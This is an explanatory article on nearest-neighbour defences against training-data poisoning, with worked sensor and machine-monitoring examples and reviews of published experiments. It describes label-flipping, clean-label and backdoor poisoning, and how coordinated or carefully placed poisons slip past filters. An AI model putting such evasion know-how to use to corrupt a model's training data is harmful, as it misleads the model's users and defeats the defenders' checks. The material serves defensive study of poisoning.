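# Nearest-neighbour filtering against training-data poisoning, and its limits on changing sensor data

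## Data poisoning and the case for checking a sample's neighbours

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training samples so that the finished machine learning model makes errors that suit the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware classifiers, image recognition systems and models of medical and financial records. Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over training. NIST lists users' corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. After release, all of these systems kept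 learning from data that strangers sent them.

Nearest-neighbour filtering is one of the simplest defences against data poisoning. Before training, the defender compares each sample with those most similar to it, and removes or relabels any sample that does not fit with its neighbours.

### How a few samples move a boundary

In activity recognition, for example, a phone or wristband records movement, and a classifier labels the readings as activities such as walking, sitting or standing. Datasets from supervised sessions are small (a popular one covers 30 volunteers), so developers are tempted to collect recordings from anyone with a phone. Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022), in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, describe how an attacker could then pose as an ordinary contributor and submit a recording of walking labelled "standing".

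A toy version has a single measurement, how much acceleration varies over a few seconds, in arbitrary units. Three honest recordings of standing measure 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three of walking measure 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. A simple classifier averages each class, which gives 0.2 and 1.2, and puts its boundary halfway between, at 0.7. The attacker then contributes two recordings of brisk walking that both measure 1.5 and are labelled "standing". The average for standing rises to 0.72 and the boundary to 0.96. The classifier now labels a shuffling walk that measures 0.9 as standing, although the clean model would have labelled it walking.

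Real classifiers use many more measurements and more flexible boundaries, but training still looks for the parameters that best fit all the samples, including the false ones. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) measured the damage to a linear classifier (one with a flat boundary) trained on 100 points when an algorithm picked the most harmful labels to reverse. Poisoning 20% of the points multiplied the average error by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 4.5 on spam and 6 on handwritten digits. Their attacker knew the data and the learning algorithm perfectly, so these figures are close to the worst case for label changes alone.

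### What the attacker changes, and to what end

Both poisoned samples in the toy example have flipped labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, defines label flipping as selectively altering labels while leaving the data unchanged. Both recordings are of real walking, so nothing in the sensor traces looks odd. A person who had watched the session would spot the false label at once.

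A clean-label poison would get past that person because its label looks right and the attacker has slightly changed the features. The attacker doesn't need to control the labelling. They leave a file or an image where the defender will collect it, and the defender labels it in good faith. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) built such poisons for image classifiers in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. When the defender adapted an already trained network to a new task, one poison image was enough to control the prediction on one chosen test image. When the defender trained the whole network, the attacker needed about 50 poison images.

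A model has a backdoor if it behaves normally until an input carries a particular trigger and then gives the answer the attacker planted, whatever the poisoned samples looked like. In the first backdoor attack by poisoning, which NIST dates to 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to the class they wanted. Later versions left the labels correct but needed more poisoned samples. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that, besides poisoning the training data, a backdoor attack requires someone to place the trigger in the input when the model is in use. On a wearable device, that would mean producing a chosen pattern of movement or a false reading on the victim's sensor.

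Attacks also differ in their aim. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the overall error rate, rather as a denial-of-service attack makes a website useless to everybody. A targeted attack is meant to cause an error on chosen inputs. Shahid and colleagues give an example of each: contributors who send in as many mislabelled recordings as they can, and an attacker who arranges for a fall caused by a heart attack to register as sitting, so that no emergency call goes out. (Backdoors fit awkwardly into this division. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) lists them as a separate type, while Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, count them as targeted.)

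Whether a poisoning attack is noticed depends on its aim. According to NIST, indiscriminate attacks can usually be detected from a model's overall accuracy, though only after the model has been trained. Targeted clean-label attacks leave that accuracy unchanged, which is why Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, calls them undetectable from overall performance. Researchers therefore measure them by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the intended error. A filter that restores a model's accuracy may have no effect on a targeted attack.

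### Neighbours, distances and reference data

To compare samples, a filter needs them as points in a feature space, the set of numerical coordinates in which it measures distances. The coordinates may be raw measurements or the internal activations of a neural network, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry. For two samples x and z with m coordinates each, it is

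d(x, z) = √((x₁ − z₁)² + (x₂ − z₂)² + … + (xₘ − zₘ)²).

The k nearest neighbours of a sample are the k samples closest to it in the filter's reference data, which is the set of samples the filter searches. A label-vote filter checks whether the sample's label agrees with most of its neighbours' labels. A distance filter checks whether the sample is unusually far from its neighbours or in an unusually sparse region.

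A label vote with k = 3 removes both poisons from the poisoned toy data. Each poison at 1.5 has the other poison and the honest walks at 1.4 and 1.2 as its neighbours, so the vote is two to one for walking. The filter also removes the honest walk at 1.4, which loses the vote two to one because its neighbours are the two poisons and the walk at 1.2. Discarding a clean sample in this way is called a false removal. It does little harm here, since the boundary ends up at 0.65, near the original 0.7. It would do more harm if the discarded recordings were the only ones from a person with an unusual gait.

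In that example, the reference data were the suspect training set itself. The defender can do better with a trusted set of samples that somebody has checked independently and the attacker cannot alter. Shahid and colleagues propose recording some sessions under supervision and on video, correcting any wrong labels, and looking for neighbours only among those sessions. Koh and colleagues object that a trusted set may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender who has plenty of trusted data can train on that and ignore the rest. Trusted sets are therefore interesting mainly when they are small, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small one is enough.

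Sensors add a further complication because their data usually come as a stream, a sequence of samples that keeps arriving, so the training set is never complete. A system that learns from a stream generally cannot keep every sample, so it keeps a limited set of recent or selected ones, called its window, as reference data.

### Four premises

Koh and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind filtering from the attacker's side. Poisons that resemble clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker who wants to do damage has to use poisons that differ from it, and a defender can protect the model by discarding whatever looks too different. The argument is sensible, but for a nearest-neighbour filter to work on live data, four things must be true.

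1. **A harmful poison differs from clean data with its label.** The label belongs in the premise because a flipped recording of walking is a perfectly normal recording, and is out of place only among samples labelled "standing". Where two classes overlap, a flip can pass for an honest borderline case. And an attacker who wants just one wrong prediction may need only a very small difference.

2. **The chosen distance shows the difference.** Euclidean distance gives every coordinate the same standing. If one feature is a tilt in degrees and another an acceleration that never exceeds 2, the tilt will settle nearly every comparison. Hundreds of irrelevant coordinates can bury the one that the attacker changed, or the change may show in a network's activations and hardly at all in the raw readings.

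3. **Most of a sample's neighbours are clean.** A low share of poisons in the whole dataset does not guarantee this, because what counts is the share nearby. Had the attacker in the toy example sent four recordings at 1.5 instead of two, each poison's three nearest neighbours would have been the other three poisons, and all four would have passed the vote.

4. **The reference data still represent clean data now.** People recover from injuries, and they move their phones from a pocket to a bag. Honest readings then drift away from the old ones (concept drift is the general name for such change), and a filter with old reference data starts to discard them.

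The third and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together. A trusted set secures the third as long as nobody tampers with it, but it goes out of date. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise defences for wearable devices for depending on curated datasets that are laborious to build and hard to keep up to date as the data change. Updating the reference data with unchecked sensor readings keeps it current but lets an attacker poison it. NIST describes the same difficulty in factories, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent plant data because the signals drift slowly, which gives an attacker the chance to feed in false signals during retraining.

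### Independent errors and coordinated poisons

Training data contain mistakes even when nobody is attacking. A volunteer taps the wrong button, or forgets to stop the recording after sitting down. Neighbour voting copes well with such mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, each sample's label is wrong with probability 10% independently of the others, and a sample's nine nearest neighbours all truly belong to its own class. The vote goes wrong only if at least five of the nine labels are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.0009. A training set of 1,000 samples would have around 100 wrong labels and perhaps one sample for which the vote is wrong.

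The calculation no longer applies if an attacker controls the same 100 samples, because the attacker chooses where they all go and the errors are no longer independent. If the samples lie in tight groups of ten, every poison has nine other poisons as its nearest neighbours, and the vote confirms all 100, even though the overall error rate is still 10%. Koh and colleagues make the general point that anomaly detectors suit anomalous points that arise independently, such as from a noisy natural process, whereas a defence against poisoning has to account for an attacker who coordinates the placement of all the points. Honest errors are not always independent either, since a loose strap can spoil a whole afternoon of recordings, but they are not deliberately placed where the filter is weakest.

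An attacker who knows the filter can do that. Papers differ in how much knowledge they assume the attacker has. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) treat poisoning as a game in which the attacker sees the clean training data and the defender's full procedure before choosing any poisons. They admit that this may seem generous, but argue that security should not rest on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. Shahid and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows a great deal, including the training algorithm and the model type, but not the defence. Any success their filter has is therefore against people who are not trying to get round it, such as careless attackers and people who make honest mistakes. A defender can learn little from it about more serious attackers.

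Steinhardt and colleagues also measured how much it matters whether the attacker can influence the filter. Their filter, which was simpler than a neighbour search, removed points too far from the average of their class. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, they calculated that no attack adding 30% poisoned data could push the error above roughly 7% if the attacker could not affect the averages. When the filter computed the averages from the poisoned data, as it must if the defender has no trusted data, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%.

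## Filtering by disagreement with neighbours' labels

The label vote predates the first known poisoning attack by more than thirty years. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, wanted to improve a classifier that gives each new sample the label of its single nearest neighbour. He intended it for tasks such as reading handwritten characters or decoding hand-sent Morse code, where a person labels some samples and a machine labels the rest. A single neighbour is unreliable where two classes overlap, because the closest sample may belong to the other class.

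Wilson's solution was to delete stray samples before classifying new ones. For each labelled sample, his procedure finds the K nearest neighbours among the other samples and notes their most common label, breaking ties at random. After checking every sample, it deletes those whose own label differs from their neighbours' most common label. Each new sample then gets the label of its nearest remaining neighbour.

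Nobody has mislabelled anything in Wilson's model. The strays are genuine members of their class that happen to lie on the wrong side, and the rule sacrifices them to get a cleaner boundary. Suppose that a share p of the samples around some point belongs to class A, and that the dataset is so large that all of a sample's neighbours come from practically the same spot. With K = 3, a sample of class A survives if at least two of its three neighbours are also A, which has probability

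q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A sample of class B survives with probability 1 − q, so the share of A among the survivors is

p′ = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Editing increases the share of whichever label already has the local majority. If p is 0.8, then p′ is about 0.97, so the nearest surviving neighbour is an A 97% of the time instead of 80%. But if an attacker has flipped so many labels around a point that only 40% of them are still true, editing lowers that share to about 27%.

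When two classes follow bell curves whose centres lie four standard deviations apart, even the best possible rule misclassifies two or three samples per hundred. Wilson calculated that editing with three neighbours came within about 10% of that minimum, assuming unlimited data and independently drawn samples. Tomek (1976) followed this up with computer simulations in *An Experiment with the Edited Nearest-Neighbor Rule*.

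### From deletion to relabelling

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu turned the vote against label flips in their 2018 paper. They reasoned that an attacker who wants the most damage from a few flips will choose samples far from the class boundary. A flipped label there is surrounded by honest labels of the other class, which makes it easy to find. Their filter does the following for each training sample:

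1. Find its k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, leaving out the sample itself.
2. Compute the share of those neighbours that hold the commonest label among them.
3. If the share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the sample that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The defender can repeat the whole pass until no label changes.

For example, a machine reading might be labelled "fault" when, with k = 5, four of its neighbours are labelled "normal" and one is labelled "fault". The most common label then has a share of 0.8. Whether or not the machine really had a fault, the filter changes the label to "normal" at η = 0.7 and keeps it as "fault" at η = 0.9, because reaching 0.9 would require all five neighbours to agree.

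The choice of η is a trade-off between missing flipped labels and damaging correct ones. The table shows this trade-off for k = 5, assuming that 20% of all labels are wrong, the errors are independent, and a sample's neighbours all truly belong to its class.

| η | Neighbours that must agree | Chance of correcting a flipped label | Chance of reversing a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 94% | 5.8% |
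| 0.7 | 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

In a set of 1,000 samples with 200 flips, the filter would leave about 58 wrong labels at η = 0.5, the same number at 0.7, and about 135 at 0.9. The first two settings give the same result because a three-to-two vote against a sample's label becomes a three-to-three tie if the sample's own label counts as a vote, so changing the label is no better or worse than keeping it.

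With two classes and η = 0.5, the condition in step 3 is always true, because one of the two labels must hold at least half of the votes. Every sample therefore receives its neighbours' majority label. (If k is even and the vote is tied, the published algorithm has no rule for choosing between the labels.) Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main experiment, so their filter replaced every label in the training set with a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction, rather than relabelling only suspicious samples. With three or more classes, a threshold of 0.5 can leave labels unchanged. For example, if seven neighbours split three, two and two, the largest share is 0.43, so the sample keeps its label.

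### How well it worked

Paudice and colleagues tested the filter against the same attack that had multiplied their linear classifier's error by between 2.8 and 6 when it flipped 20% of the training labels. The attack flipped labels one at a time, each time flipping the one that most increased the error. For each of three datasets (breast tumours, spam, and handwritten 1s and 7s), they made ten random splits with 100 samples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing, and trained the classifier with and without the filter.

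With 20% of the labels flipped, the filter kept the error close to that of training on clean data for the tumour and spam data, and very slightly above it for the digits. Without an attack, the filter made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it relabelled some genuine samples. The authors consider this loss acceptable.

Larger values of k did better under heavy poisoning, and smaller values did slightly better with little or no poisoning. The advantage of a larger k under heavy poisoning is expected if label errors are independent. With 20% of labels flipped, a majority of five neighbours is wrong 5.8% of the time and a majority of fifteen only 0.4% of the time. But fifteen neighbours are 15% of a training set of 100, and some of them may be far away, in the other class. Wilson estimated that his rule needs roughly 50 × K samples to approach its theoretical performance, and his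 examples had a single measurement each, while the digits have 784. Lower values of the threshold η also held up better as poisoning increased, but did slightly worse when there was no attack.

These are good results, with two reservations. First, the defender chose k by checking performance on the 100 validation samples, which the attacker could not touch. Paudice and colleagues call this a small trusted dataset, but it was as large as the training set. Koh and colleagues' objection to plentiful trusted data applies here, because the defender could have trained on those 100 samples. The experiment did not test this, so it doesn't show how much the filter added. Second, the attacker did not try to evade the filter. Paudice and colleagues left two cases for future work: attackers who try to avoid detection, and poisoned samples designed to work together.

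Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, later tested the filter with more kinds of classifier, using two sets of handwritten digits and Iris, a small table of flower measurements with 150 samples in three classes. On one of the digit sets, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) recognised an average of 91% of each class's samples after filtering when 10% of the labels had been randomly flipped, and 80% when 20% had been. On Iris, the figures were 87% at 10% flips, 93% at 15% and 81% at 20%. The rise at 15% suggests that 150 samples are too few for a precise measurement. Random flips are also the easy case for a vote among neighbours, because their errors are independent.

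### Removing or relabelling

Relabelling keeps the sample, so if the neighbours' vote is right, the classifier gains a correct example that deletion would not provide. If the vote is wrong, relabelling does more harm than deletion because it gives a correctly labelled sample a false label, as a label-flipping attack would, instead of only removing it.

In the toy data on standing and walking, the attacker's two poisons at 1.5 moved the boundary from 0.7 to 0.96. Deleting them along with the honest walk at 1.4 moved it to 0.65. If the filter relabels all three instead, the two poisons correctly become "walking", but the honest walk becomes "standing". The averages are then 0.5 for standing and 1.3 for walking, so the boundary is at 0.9 and the attacker keeps most of the gain. A second pass corrects the honest walk's label, because the recordings at 1.5 now have true labels, which are therefore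 in the majority around it. The boundary then settles at 0.76. Where false labels have the majority, however, further passes can spread them.

Deleting samples can also reduce accuracy when a dataset is small. Paracha compared the relabelling filter with a method that deletes samples if they make a model perform worse. After the deletions, the accuracy of a small neural network fell to about 52% on Iris and on one of the digit sets, which Paracha attributes to the loss of training data. The comparison deserves caution because the deletion method does not use neighbours. The thesis also prints the same row of random-forest results for this method under two different datasets, so at least one of those entries is probably wrong.

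In equipment monitoring, it can be more practical to send a flagged reading to a technician than to handle it automatically, because the technician may be able to look up whether the machine really failed that day. This works if the filter flags ten readings a week, but not if it flags thousands.

### Class boundaries and rare faults

Near the boundary between two classes, genuine samples often have a different label from most of their neighbours. A slow walk looks much like restless standing, and a worn bearing that still works may vibrate like one that is about to fail. Paudice and colleagues accept that their filter will relabel genuine samples in such regions, but they expect it to affect similar fractions of both classes and so do little harm to the classifier.

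That expectation is reasonable for classes of similar size. The smaller class made up at least 37% of each of their datasets, but faults in a working machine are far rarer.

Suppose that a set of 1,000 readings includes three genuine readings of a rare fault, which lie close together and are otherwise surrounded by normal readings. With k = 7, each of the three has the other two and five normal readings as neighbours. The vote is five to two for "normal" each time, so the filter flags all three. Deleting them leaves the classifier with no examples of the fault, while relabelling them gives it three examples of the fault labelled "normal".

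Raising the threshold to η = 0.75 would preserve these fault labels, since five out of seven is a share of only 0.71. Setting k = 3 would also preserve them, because each fault reading would then have two fault neighbours and one normal one. But both changes weaken the filter against heavy flipping. An isolated group of m samples wins a simple majority vote only if m − 1 is more than half of k, so with k = 7 the group needs at least five members. A defender who raises k to withstand more flips therefore also raises the number of times a fault must occur before the filter keeps its labels.

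Choosing k on validation data may not reveal the problem. If three readings in a thousand are faults, a classifier that misses all of them loses only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a larger k might gain more than that on the other readings. The defender has to count false removals (or false relabellings) separately for each class, which for a rare fault requires some confirmed examples.

### Can a vote work if the labels are false?

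Using labels to detect false labels may seem circular. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that Deep k-NN, which takes a vote among the labels of the nearest neighbours in a neural network's activations, "provides no advantages when labels themselves are manipulated". They make this claim in their review of earlier defences but did not test it, because all the attacks in their own experiments left the labels intact.

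A label vote can counter poisoning even though the neighbours' labels may be poisoned too. In the 2018 experiment, one label in five was manipulated, and the vote undid nearly all of the damage. Relying on possibly poisoned labels is harmless as long as true labels outnumber false ones among a sample's neighbours, and flips chosen for maximum damage tend to hit samples that meet this condition.

The claim is nearly right in one important case, though. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping labels alone. The attack flipped 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a training set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In one version, the model then classified 95% of dogs with the trigger as cats. Dey and Islam scored each training image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different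 label.

The score was almost useless when distances were measured in the activations of the model trained on the flipped labels. It ranked a flipped image as more suspicious than a clean one 54.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training had moved the flipped images towards their false class, so their labels matched those of their new neighbours. With activations from DINOv2, a public image network trained without these labels, the same score ranked the pair correctly 96.7% of the time. The vote works only if most nearby labels are true, and which images are nearby depends on the feature space.

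Even the better score gave only partial protection. Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images with the highest scores and retrained the classifier, and the backdoor still worked on 53.6% of the dogs. In another version of the attack, which made the model classify trucks as deer, deleting 2,981 images cut the success rate from 99.7% to 8.6%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 89.5% to 92.0%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained on clean labels, so deleting 6% of the samples does little harm to accuracy in a dataset of this size.

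Overlap between the classes may explain the gap between the two attacks. Before running any attack, the researchers counted the dogs that an attacker could relabel as cats without more than half of their neighbours disagreeing with the new label. The count was 265 for dogs relabelled as cats and zero for trucks relabelled as deer. A different filter, which compared each image with the average of its class, also removed the truck attack almost completely, but left about a quarter of the attack in place on three pairs with counts above zero. Only one pair had a count of zero, so the pattern is plausible but not yet a dependable test.

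An attacker who knows about the vote can limit the flips to such overlapping regions, but this weakens the attack. Dey and Islam simulated this for dogs and cats, with a filter that deleted 5% of the data. The backdoor worked 13.8% of the time with the filter and only four or five percentage points more often without it, compared with 95% for the unrestricted attack. A model trained on clean labels makes the same mistake on 6.1% of dogs with the trigger. Most of the protection therefore came from the flips that the attacker had to give up. The simulated attacker could choose which images to flip but did not redesign the attack around the restriction, so a more capable attacker might do better.

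## Filtering by distance and local density

A label vote cannot detect a poisoned sample that lies far from all others if its nearest neighbours share its label. Suppose the attacker adds one recording to the toy data on standing and walking. It measures 9.0, far more than walking produces, and is labelled "walking". Its three nearest neighbours are the three honest walks, so the vote is unanimous and the filter keeps the recording. This raises the average for walking from 1.2 to 3.15 and the boundary from 0.7 to about 1.7. The classifier then labels all three honest walks as standing.

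A distance filter would remove that recording because nothing else is near it. The usual score is the distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, 2000) proposed this score. With k = 3, the recording at 9.0 scores 8.0, and no honest recording scores more than 1.1. If the score used only the nearest neighbour, two odd samples close together would both score low. Using the k-th neighbour prevents this for k of 2 or more, but a tight group of more than k odd samples can still score low.

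### Dense and sparse clusters

Suppose a vibration sensor on a machine reads 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 when the machine is idling, and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 when it is under load. All ten readings are genuine and labelled "normal". An attacker adds a reading of 2.0, also labelled "normal", so that a worn bearing in an idling machine will not raise an alarm. The table gives two scores for each reading, both with k = 2.

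| Reading | Distance to 2nd neighbour | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| Idling: 1.0 and 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| Idling: 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| Idling: 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Poison: 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.33 |
| Under load: 6 and 10 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Under load: 7 and 9 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Under load: 8 | 1 | 0.67 |

The poison has a lower distance score than any reading taken under load. A threshold low enough to catch it would also remove all five of those readings, leaving the model with no examples of the machine under load. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues described the same problem in *LOF*, also published in 2000. They imagined 400 widely spaced points, 100 tightly packed ones and a stray just outside the tight cluster. If the gaps in the loose cluster are larger than the stray's distance from the tight one, a single cut-off distance cannot flag the stray without also flagging the loose cluster.

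Their solution, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a sample with the density around its neighbours. Let D(z) be the distance from a sample z to its k-th nearest neighbour. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each of x's k nearest neighbours z, take the reachability distance, which is d(x, z) or D(z), whichever is larger. This stops tiny differences between close samples from having a large effect on the result.
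2. The local density of x is 1 divided by the average of those k reachability distances.
3. The local outlier factor of x is the average local density of its k neighbours, divided by the local density of x.

The poison's two neighbours are 1.4 and 1.3, at distances of 0.6 and 0.7. The average distance is 0.65, so the poison's density is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Each neighbour has an average reachability distance of 0.15, so its density is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. The poison's factor is the neighbours' density divided by its own, which is 0.65/0.15, or about 4.33. Because the factor depends only on ratios, the two clean clusters get identical factors even though one is ten times as spread out as the other. Breunig and colleagues proved that the factor stays close to 1 for samples deep inside an evenly spaced cluster. Any threshold between 1.25 and 4.33 would remove only the poison.

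Local comparison also makes the filter strict wherever the data are dense. If an honest idling reading of 1.7 replaced the reading at 2.0, it would have a factor of 2.33, although it is only 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. Repeated values also cause problems, especially with sensors that round their output. If an idling machine reports exactly 1.2 a hundred times, the density there is infinite, and a reading of 1.3 whose neighbours are all among those repeats gets an infinite factor. Breunig and colleagues assumed that the data contain no such duplicates, and suggested counting only neighbours at distinct positions when duplicates do occur.

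### Four anomaly filters without a neighbour search

Koh and colleagues consider the k-th-neighbour distance, with k = 5, alongside four other filters for two-class data. In the formulas below, a is the average of the sample's labelled class and b is the average of the other class.

| Filter | Score of a sample x | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Class centroid | d(x, a) | The sample is far from the average of its class |
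| Slab | size of (a − b) · (x − a), ignoring the sign | It is far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Training loss | max(0, 1 − y f(x)) | A model trained on all the data fits its label badly |
| Low-rank subspace | d(x, x′) | It breaks the usual relations between coordinates |

The centroid filter suits a class that forms one compact cluster. The machine's "normal" class forms two, and with the poison included its average is about 4.4, a value the machine never produces. The poison at 2.0 is closer to this average than nine of the ten clean readings are, so the filter would discard those nine before the poison.

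Steinhardt and colleagues used the slab filter to measure a sample's offset from its class average only along the direction that separates the classes. The dot in its formula means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose a sample's own class has its average at (0, 0) and the other class at (4, 0). A sample at (0, 5) has a centroid score of 5 but a slab score of 0, because its offset is at right angles to that direction. A sample at (3, 0) has a centroid score of only 3 but a slab score of 12. It is close to the other class's average, so it is more likely to shift the boundary.

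The loss filter learns the relevant direction from the data. In its formula, y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the model's output, whose sign gives the predicted class. A sample scores 0 if the model predicts its label by a large enough margin. A sample with a label of +1 and an output of −2 scores 3. The filter's weakness is that the model has already been trained on the poisons and may have learned to fit them.

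For the low-rank filter, the defender uses singular-value decomposition to find the few directions that best reproduce the whole dataset. The point x′ is the closest point to x that can be written as a combination of those directions. For example, if two sensors on a shaft normally give equal readings, the honest data lie along a line. A reading of 3 on one and 1 on the other is about 1.4 away from that line, although either value alone would be normal. A reading of 30 on both lies on the line, so it scores 0 even if 30 is far outside the normal range.

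Distance filters can fail even when they use the true class averages. When Steinhardt and colleagues gave the centroid and slab filters the true averages for a set of film reviews, an attack that added 3% poisoned data still raised the classifier's error from 12% to 23%. They attributed this to the many irrelevant features in the text, which allowed an attacker to create harmful points that were not far from the average.

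### Choosing the threshold

These scores only rank the samples, so the defender must still choose a cutoff. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the n highest-scoring points as outliers. Koh and colleagues also used a fixed quota, removing the highest-scoring 5% of each class to defend against attacks that added at most 3% poisoned data.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 samples, 300 of them poisoned, and the filter removes 500. At best, it ranks the samples perfectly and removes all 300 poisoned samples, but the other 200 removals (40%) are still clean samples. A score unrelated to poisoning would remove about 15 poisoned samples and 485 clean ones. At worst, all 500 removed samples are clean, which raises the poisoned share of the data from 3.0% to 3.2%. If nobody has attacked the dataset, the filter still discards 500 clean samples.

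Applying the quota to each class separately can make even the best case worse. If each class has 5,000 samples and all 300 poisons have the same label, the filter removes 250 samples from the poisoned class and 250 clean samples from the other. At least 50 poisons remain.

A defender who knew the number of poisons could set the quota to match. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors for text on 100 poisons mixed with 5,040 ordinary examples, and set the cut-off to flag 2% because about 2% of the mixture was poisoned. A real defender would have to guess the number, and too high a guess would remove clean data. Han and colleagues write that filters without independently checked samples tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisons.

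With a trusted set, the defender can instead base the threshold on clean scores. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, a companion to the work on relabelling, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) scored the trusted samples of each class and put the threshold at a chosen percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, a filter should remove about 1% of new clean samples, or 97 of the 9,700 in the example above, whether there are 300 poisons or none. This limits false removals as long as new clean data resemble the trusted set, but it does not limit the number of poisons that pass.

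### Distance and label votes compared

A flipped label can leave a distance score unchanged. If an attacker relabels a correctly labelled walk at 1.2 as "standing", the recording is still 0.2 from the walks at 1.0 and 1.4. Koh and colleagues' version of the neighbour distance searches both classes together, so it would give this recording the same score with either label. A vote among the three nearest neighbours would reveal the flip, because at least two of them are labelled "walking".

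The result changes if the filter looks for neighbours only among samples with the same label, as Paudice and colleagues did by training a separate detector for each class. The flipped walk is then 0.9 away from the nearest honest recording of standing, at 0.3, while honest recordings of standing are only 0.1 apart. A distance filter that treats each label separately can therefore catch flips between well-separated classes, but not where the classes overlap.

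The vote has the opposite weakness. It counts the labels of a recording's k nearest neighbours however far away they are, as the recording at 9.0 showed. Using both filters would cover both cases, but it would also remove every clean recording that either filter removes. For example, the distance filter might remove the recordings of a person with an unusual gait even if every neighbour votes for the right label.

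### Tests against poisoning

In the study by Paudice and colleagues, an algorithm altered each poison's features to maximise a linear classifier's error, limited only by the range of values each feature could take. The defender had a trusted set but did not know the number of poisons. On spam data, poisoning equal to 20% of the training set raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the k-th-neighbour filter at k = 5 and the 99th percentile, the error was 11.4% at every level of poisoning from 0 to 20%, which suggests that the filter removed all the poisons. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 11.1%.

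On handwritten 1s and 7s, the same amount of poisoning raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. The distance filter reduced it to 7.0%, nearly twice the clean figure. The local outlier factor reduced it to 7.9% at the 99th percentile but only to 15.5% at the 90th, even though the lower percentile removes more samples. Paudice and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of estimating density accurately with many features. Each digit has 784 features, while each email has 54.

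This success was partly due to a crude attack. Measuring the distance to the closest of just 20 randomly chosen trusted samples worked about as well, giving errors of 11.6% on spam and 7.0% on digits. The poisons were apparently so far from honest data that a rough comparison was enough. The trusted sets were also as large as the training sets (200 emails and 800 digits), as in the relabelling experiment.

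Random label flips were harder to remove. Flipping labels in the spam data at the 20% level gave an error of 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with the 20-sample version. The flips did less damage than the altered features without a filter, but more with one. Paudice and colleagues concluded that an attack's power and detectability have to be judged together.

Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) compared the label vote with both kinds of distance filter in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*. They used seven small datasets: two of handwritten digits, two of clothing images, and one each of tumours, spam and artificial points. Poisons made up 10% of each training set. They came from an indiscriminate attack that gave a sample a false label, then altered its features to do more harm. The vote rejected a sample if more than 60% of its ten nearest neighbours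 shared a different label. The distance filters followed Paudice and colleagues' method, including its use of trusted data.

Müller and colleagues also tested their own defence, which used neither trusted data nor the true share of poisoned samples. It trains a neural network on the poisoned data, removes the samples whose labels are least likely under the network, and repeats. The method closely resembles the loss filter, but it sets the cutoff where the likelihoods rise most steeply instead of using a quota.

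The reported false positives (clean samples removed) and false negatives (poisons kept) are shares of the whole training set, which makes the error rates look smaller than they are. Since only 10% of the samples were poisons, a false-negative figure of 1.8% means the filter missed 18% of the poisons.

| Filter | False positives | False negatives | Poisons missed | Poisons missed on spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
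| Label vote | 3.1% | 1.8% | 18% | 51% |
| k-th-neighbour distance | 4.7% | 3.6% | 36% | 97% |
| Local outlier factor | 3.7% | 3.1% | 31% | 75% |
| Müller and colleagues' defence | 1.6% | 2.2% | 22% | 55% |

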